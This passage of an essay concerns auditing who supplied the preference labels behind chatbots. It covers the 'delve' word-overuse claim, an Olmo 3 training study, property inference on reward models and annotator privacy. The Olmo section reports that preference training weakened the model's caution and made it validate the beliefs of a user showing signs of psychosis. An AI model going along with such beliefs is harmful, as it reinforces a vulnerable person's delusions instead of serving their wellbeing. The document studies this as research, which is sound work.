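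Juzek and Ward also suggest explanations for the overused words that have nothing to do with Africa. Most of the words were already spreading before ChatGPT existed, and annotators, who tend to be young, may have favored them. Or hurried annotators anywhere may treat an impressive word as a sign of quality when they skim unfamiliar text. The favorite words also change between models. In their test, GPT-4o-mini used "delves" only 23 times per million words, but "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. If word choice revealed annotators' dialect, this change would suggest a new set of annotators, but OpenAI may just have changed its training or tried to suppress "delve".

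Post-training probably made chatbots overuse these words, and preference labels may well have contributed. The claim about African annotators remains unproven. Similar claims about other habits often have less evidence. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines chatbots' habit of correcting a phrase for emphasis ("not a tool, a partner") and concludes that human feedback is probably the decisive cause, but acknowledges that it did not compare any chatbot with its base model.

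### Following Olmo 3 through training

The blog post *where do llm values come from* shows that an auditor can learn much more when a developer publishes everything. The researchers tested Olmo 3 after each stage of training with 43,960 requests, each forcing a choice between two of 265 values. A language model judged which value each reply favored, and a Bradley–Terry model turned these judgments into a ranking.

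The finished Olmo gave safety a fairly low priority. Versions saved during training point to preference training as the cause, since it undid much of the caution Olmo had learned from example replies. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, changed little. Someone who tested only the finished model might have blamed careless annotators or the base model.

Even this test partly measured how often a model refused requests. For many values, the sample reply with the highest grade was a refusal, so a model that refused more would appear to care more about, say, intellectual property. The researchers wrote a second set of requests that avoided refusals, but scores for safety-related values still tended to rise and fall together. A list of 265 values may therefore provide only a few independent clues about who supplied the labels, which would make it harder to identify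 a group by combining many small differences.

The researchers also trained an earlier version of Olmo on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. The preferred replies in that dataset are safer than the rejected ones, but both replies in a typical pair were less safe than what Olmo would have written, so learning to imitate the better one made the model less safe. An investigator who compared the model before and after training would have wrongly concluded that the annotators preferred harmful replies. A reward model should be less prone to this error because it only has to score the two replies, not write them.

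In another experiment, the researchers reversed the labels on 16,000 of Olmo's own preference pairs. The original labels made the model somewhat less safe, and the reversed labels made it safer by a larger amount. Labels of equal strength can therefore change a model by different amounts depending on its existing tendencies. An auditor who measures the effect of adding one group's labels can't assume that removing them would have an equal and opposite effect.

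The researchers could not fully explain the changes from the training data either. After preference training, Olmo began to validate the beliefs of a user who showed signs of psychosis. The researchers scored every training pair by its influence on this behavior. The most influential pair rewarded going along with a request, but other pairs rewarded refusing, and the scores did not explain why the first kind prevailed. The researchers predicted changes in values from the training data better than chance but called the results "somewhat inconclusive". One dataset of faulty code lowered some safety-related values, although its text was unrelated to them.

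Direct tracing is still far more reliable than inference from outside, because it shows at which stage a value changed and which dataset the model was learning from at the time. To identify the people who made the choices in that dataset, an auditor also needs records like those in PRISM.

### When a model or a document supplies the labels

The ratings that train a reward model sometimes come from another model or from a chatbot's users instead of recruited annotators, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. Lodoen and Orchard show an example of ChatGPT prompting a user to choose between two replies, and presume that OpenAI uses the answers to train later reward models. If so, the annotator pool consists of the users who choose to answer.

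Written specifications make the source of a model's values harder to define. In 2022 Anthropic gave crowdworkers instructions and daily guidance but let them use their common sense about what counted as helpful or harmless. The Olmo researchers note that developers now deliberately train recent Claude and ChatGPT models to have a certain character. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has published a Model Spec for its models. When a language model applies such a document to pairs of replies, as in Gaebler and colleagues' experiment, the model produces each label using criteria set by whoever wrote the document.

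If an AI supplied every label, there is no share of women in the annotator pool to estimate. A property inference attack would still produce an estimate, because a regression trained to convert reward scores into a percentage of women will do so for any reward model, including one trained entirely on GPT-4's judgments. An auditor can guard against this by training some of her shadow models on AI labels. If she can't distinguish the target model from those, she should not report an estimate of its annotators' gender.

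She can still investigate how much the document and the model that applied it each contributed. She could have two language models label the same pairs under each of two documents, much as researchers cross two base models with two datasets. A preference that changes only with the labelling model probably comes from that model's own training, which may have included human feedback from an earlier pool. Clifford and colleagues' results suggest that both the document and the model may matter.

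### An audit of the "delve" claim

An audit should begin with a claim that evidence could refute, such as "People in Africa supplied more than half of the preference labels." This claim specifies a group, a quantity and a stage of training, whereas "African annotators shaped this model" is too vague. It also counts labels instead of people, and the Anthropic figures show that the two measures can differ greatly.

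The auditor then needs questions on which the groups differ. She asks people in Africa and elsewhere to judge the same pairs of replies under the same instructions, ideally the developer's own. Small differences are expensive to measure. With 4,000 independent choices from each side, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{4000} + \frac{0.5^2}{4000}} \approx 0.011.$$

If Africans picked the abstracts with more of the flagged words 52.4% of the time and everyone else did so 50% of the time, the gap would be only about two standard errors. It would be even less certain if each person made many of the choices. The auditor should therefore look for pairs with larger gaps and measure those gaps again with new participants, because the largest differences in any sample are partly luck.

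Next, the auditor needs to separate the effect of the labels from that of the starting model, preferably by comparing reward models built on the same base. This matters even for familiar traits such as gender bias. In its 2022 paper on its helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic found that gender bias in the finished models correlated very strongly with bias in the starting models.

The auditor should also show that her method can detect an annotator pool when there is one. For this positive control, a colleague trains reward models on pools of known make-up, for example 20%, 50% and 80% African, and gives them to her without revealing which is which. As negative controls, the colleague adds models trained on AI labels and, as in the proposed PRISM test, models trained on pools whose members' regions have been shuffled.

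The controls also reveal how to correct the estimate. Suppose her method reads 35% on average when the true share is 20%, and 65% when the true share is 80%. The readings then follow

$$\text{reading} = 25 + 0.5 \times \text{true share},$$

with both in percent. If the target model reads 60%, the best estimate of the true share is 70%. The correction doubles the error as well. If readings for identical pools vary with a standard deviation of 6 points between training runs, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 12 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 46% to 94%. The auditor could not conclude that people in Africa supplied most of the labels, although her best guess would be well above half. And this interval covers only the variation between runs. It does not allow for the chance that the developer used different prompts or instructions from hers.

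Finally, she should list what no analysis of this model could settle. If the developer hired all its annotators in Africa through one contractor that gave them its own training, she cannot separate the effects of region and contractor, much like those of education and recruitment wave in Community Alignment. If no pair of replies touched on religion, the annotators' religious views left no trace in the model. Unless documents or witnesses confirm who did the labelling, her report should say only that the model behaves like reward models trained on pools of a certain make-up.

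### Disclosure and annotators' privacy

Much of this effort would be unnecessary if developers disclosed who labeled their data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argued in 2022 that alignment data should be a public good. It proposed that an independent organization with legal, ethical and cultural expertise could create preference datasets and give more of society a say in them. It also warned that companies might cite users' privacy as a reason for secrecy, and recommended keeping alignment data separate from commercial data so that companies could share the alignment data. Juzek and Ward suspect that companies obscure their procedures partly to avoid scrutiny of how they treat annotators.

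Annotators have their own reasons to want some secrecy. Hartmann and colleagues list leaking labelers' preferences as a privacy risk and checking developers' safety claims as a benefit, and both depend on what a model retains from training. Ordinary disclosures can expose people too. The InstructGPT paper thanks its labelers by name, and its survey has several categories with a single respondent, including one nonbinary person and one aged 55 to 64. The survey was anonymous and doesn't combine the categories into profiles, which offers some protection, but a reader who knows one of the named labelers might still guess which answers that person gave.

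Developers could publish most of what an auditor needs without such risks. They could report the share of labels that came from each broad group, merge any category with fewer than, say, ten people, and add a little noise to the totals. The noise would hardly matter in a pool of 1,000, but in a pool of 40, changing a count by one or two people would move a group's share by 2.5 to 5 percentage points, and merging small categories would hide most nationalities. Small pools therefore need a different arrangement, such as letting an auditor examine the linked records under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the conclusions. For pools of any size, developers could publish the annotators' instructions and the share of labels that came from AI, since neither reveals anything about an individual.
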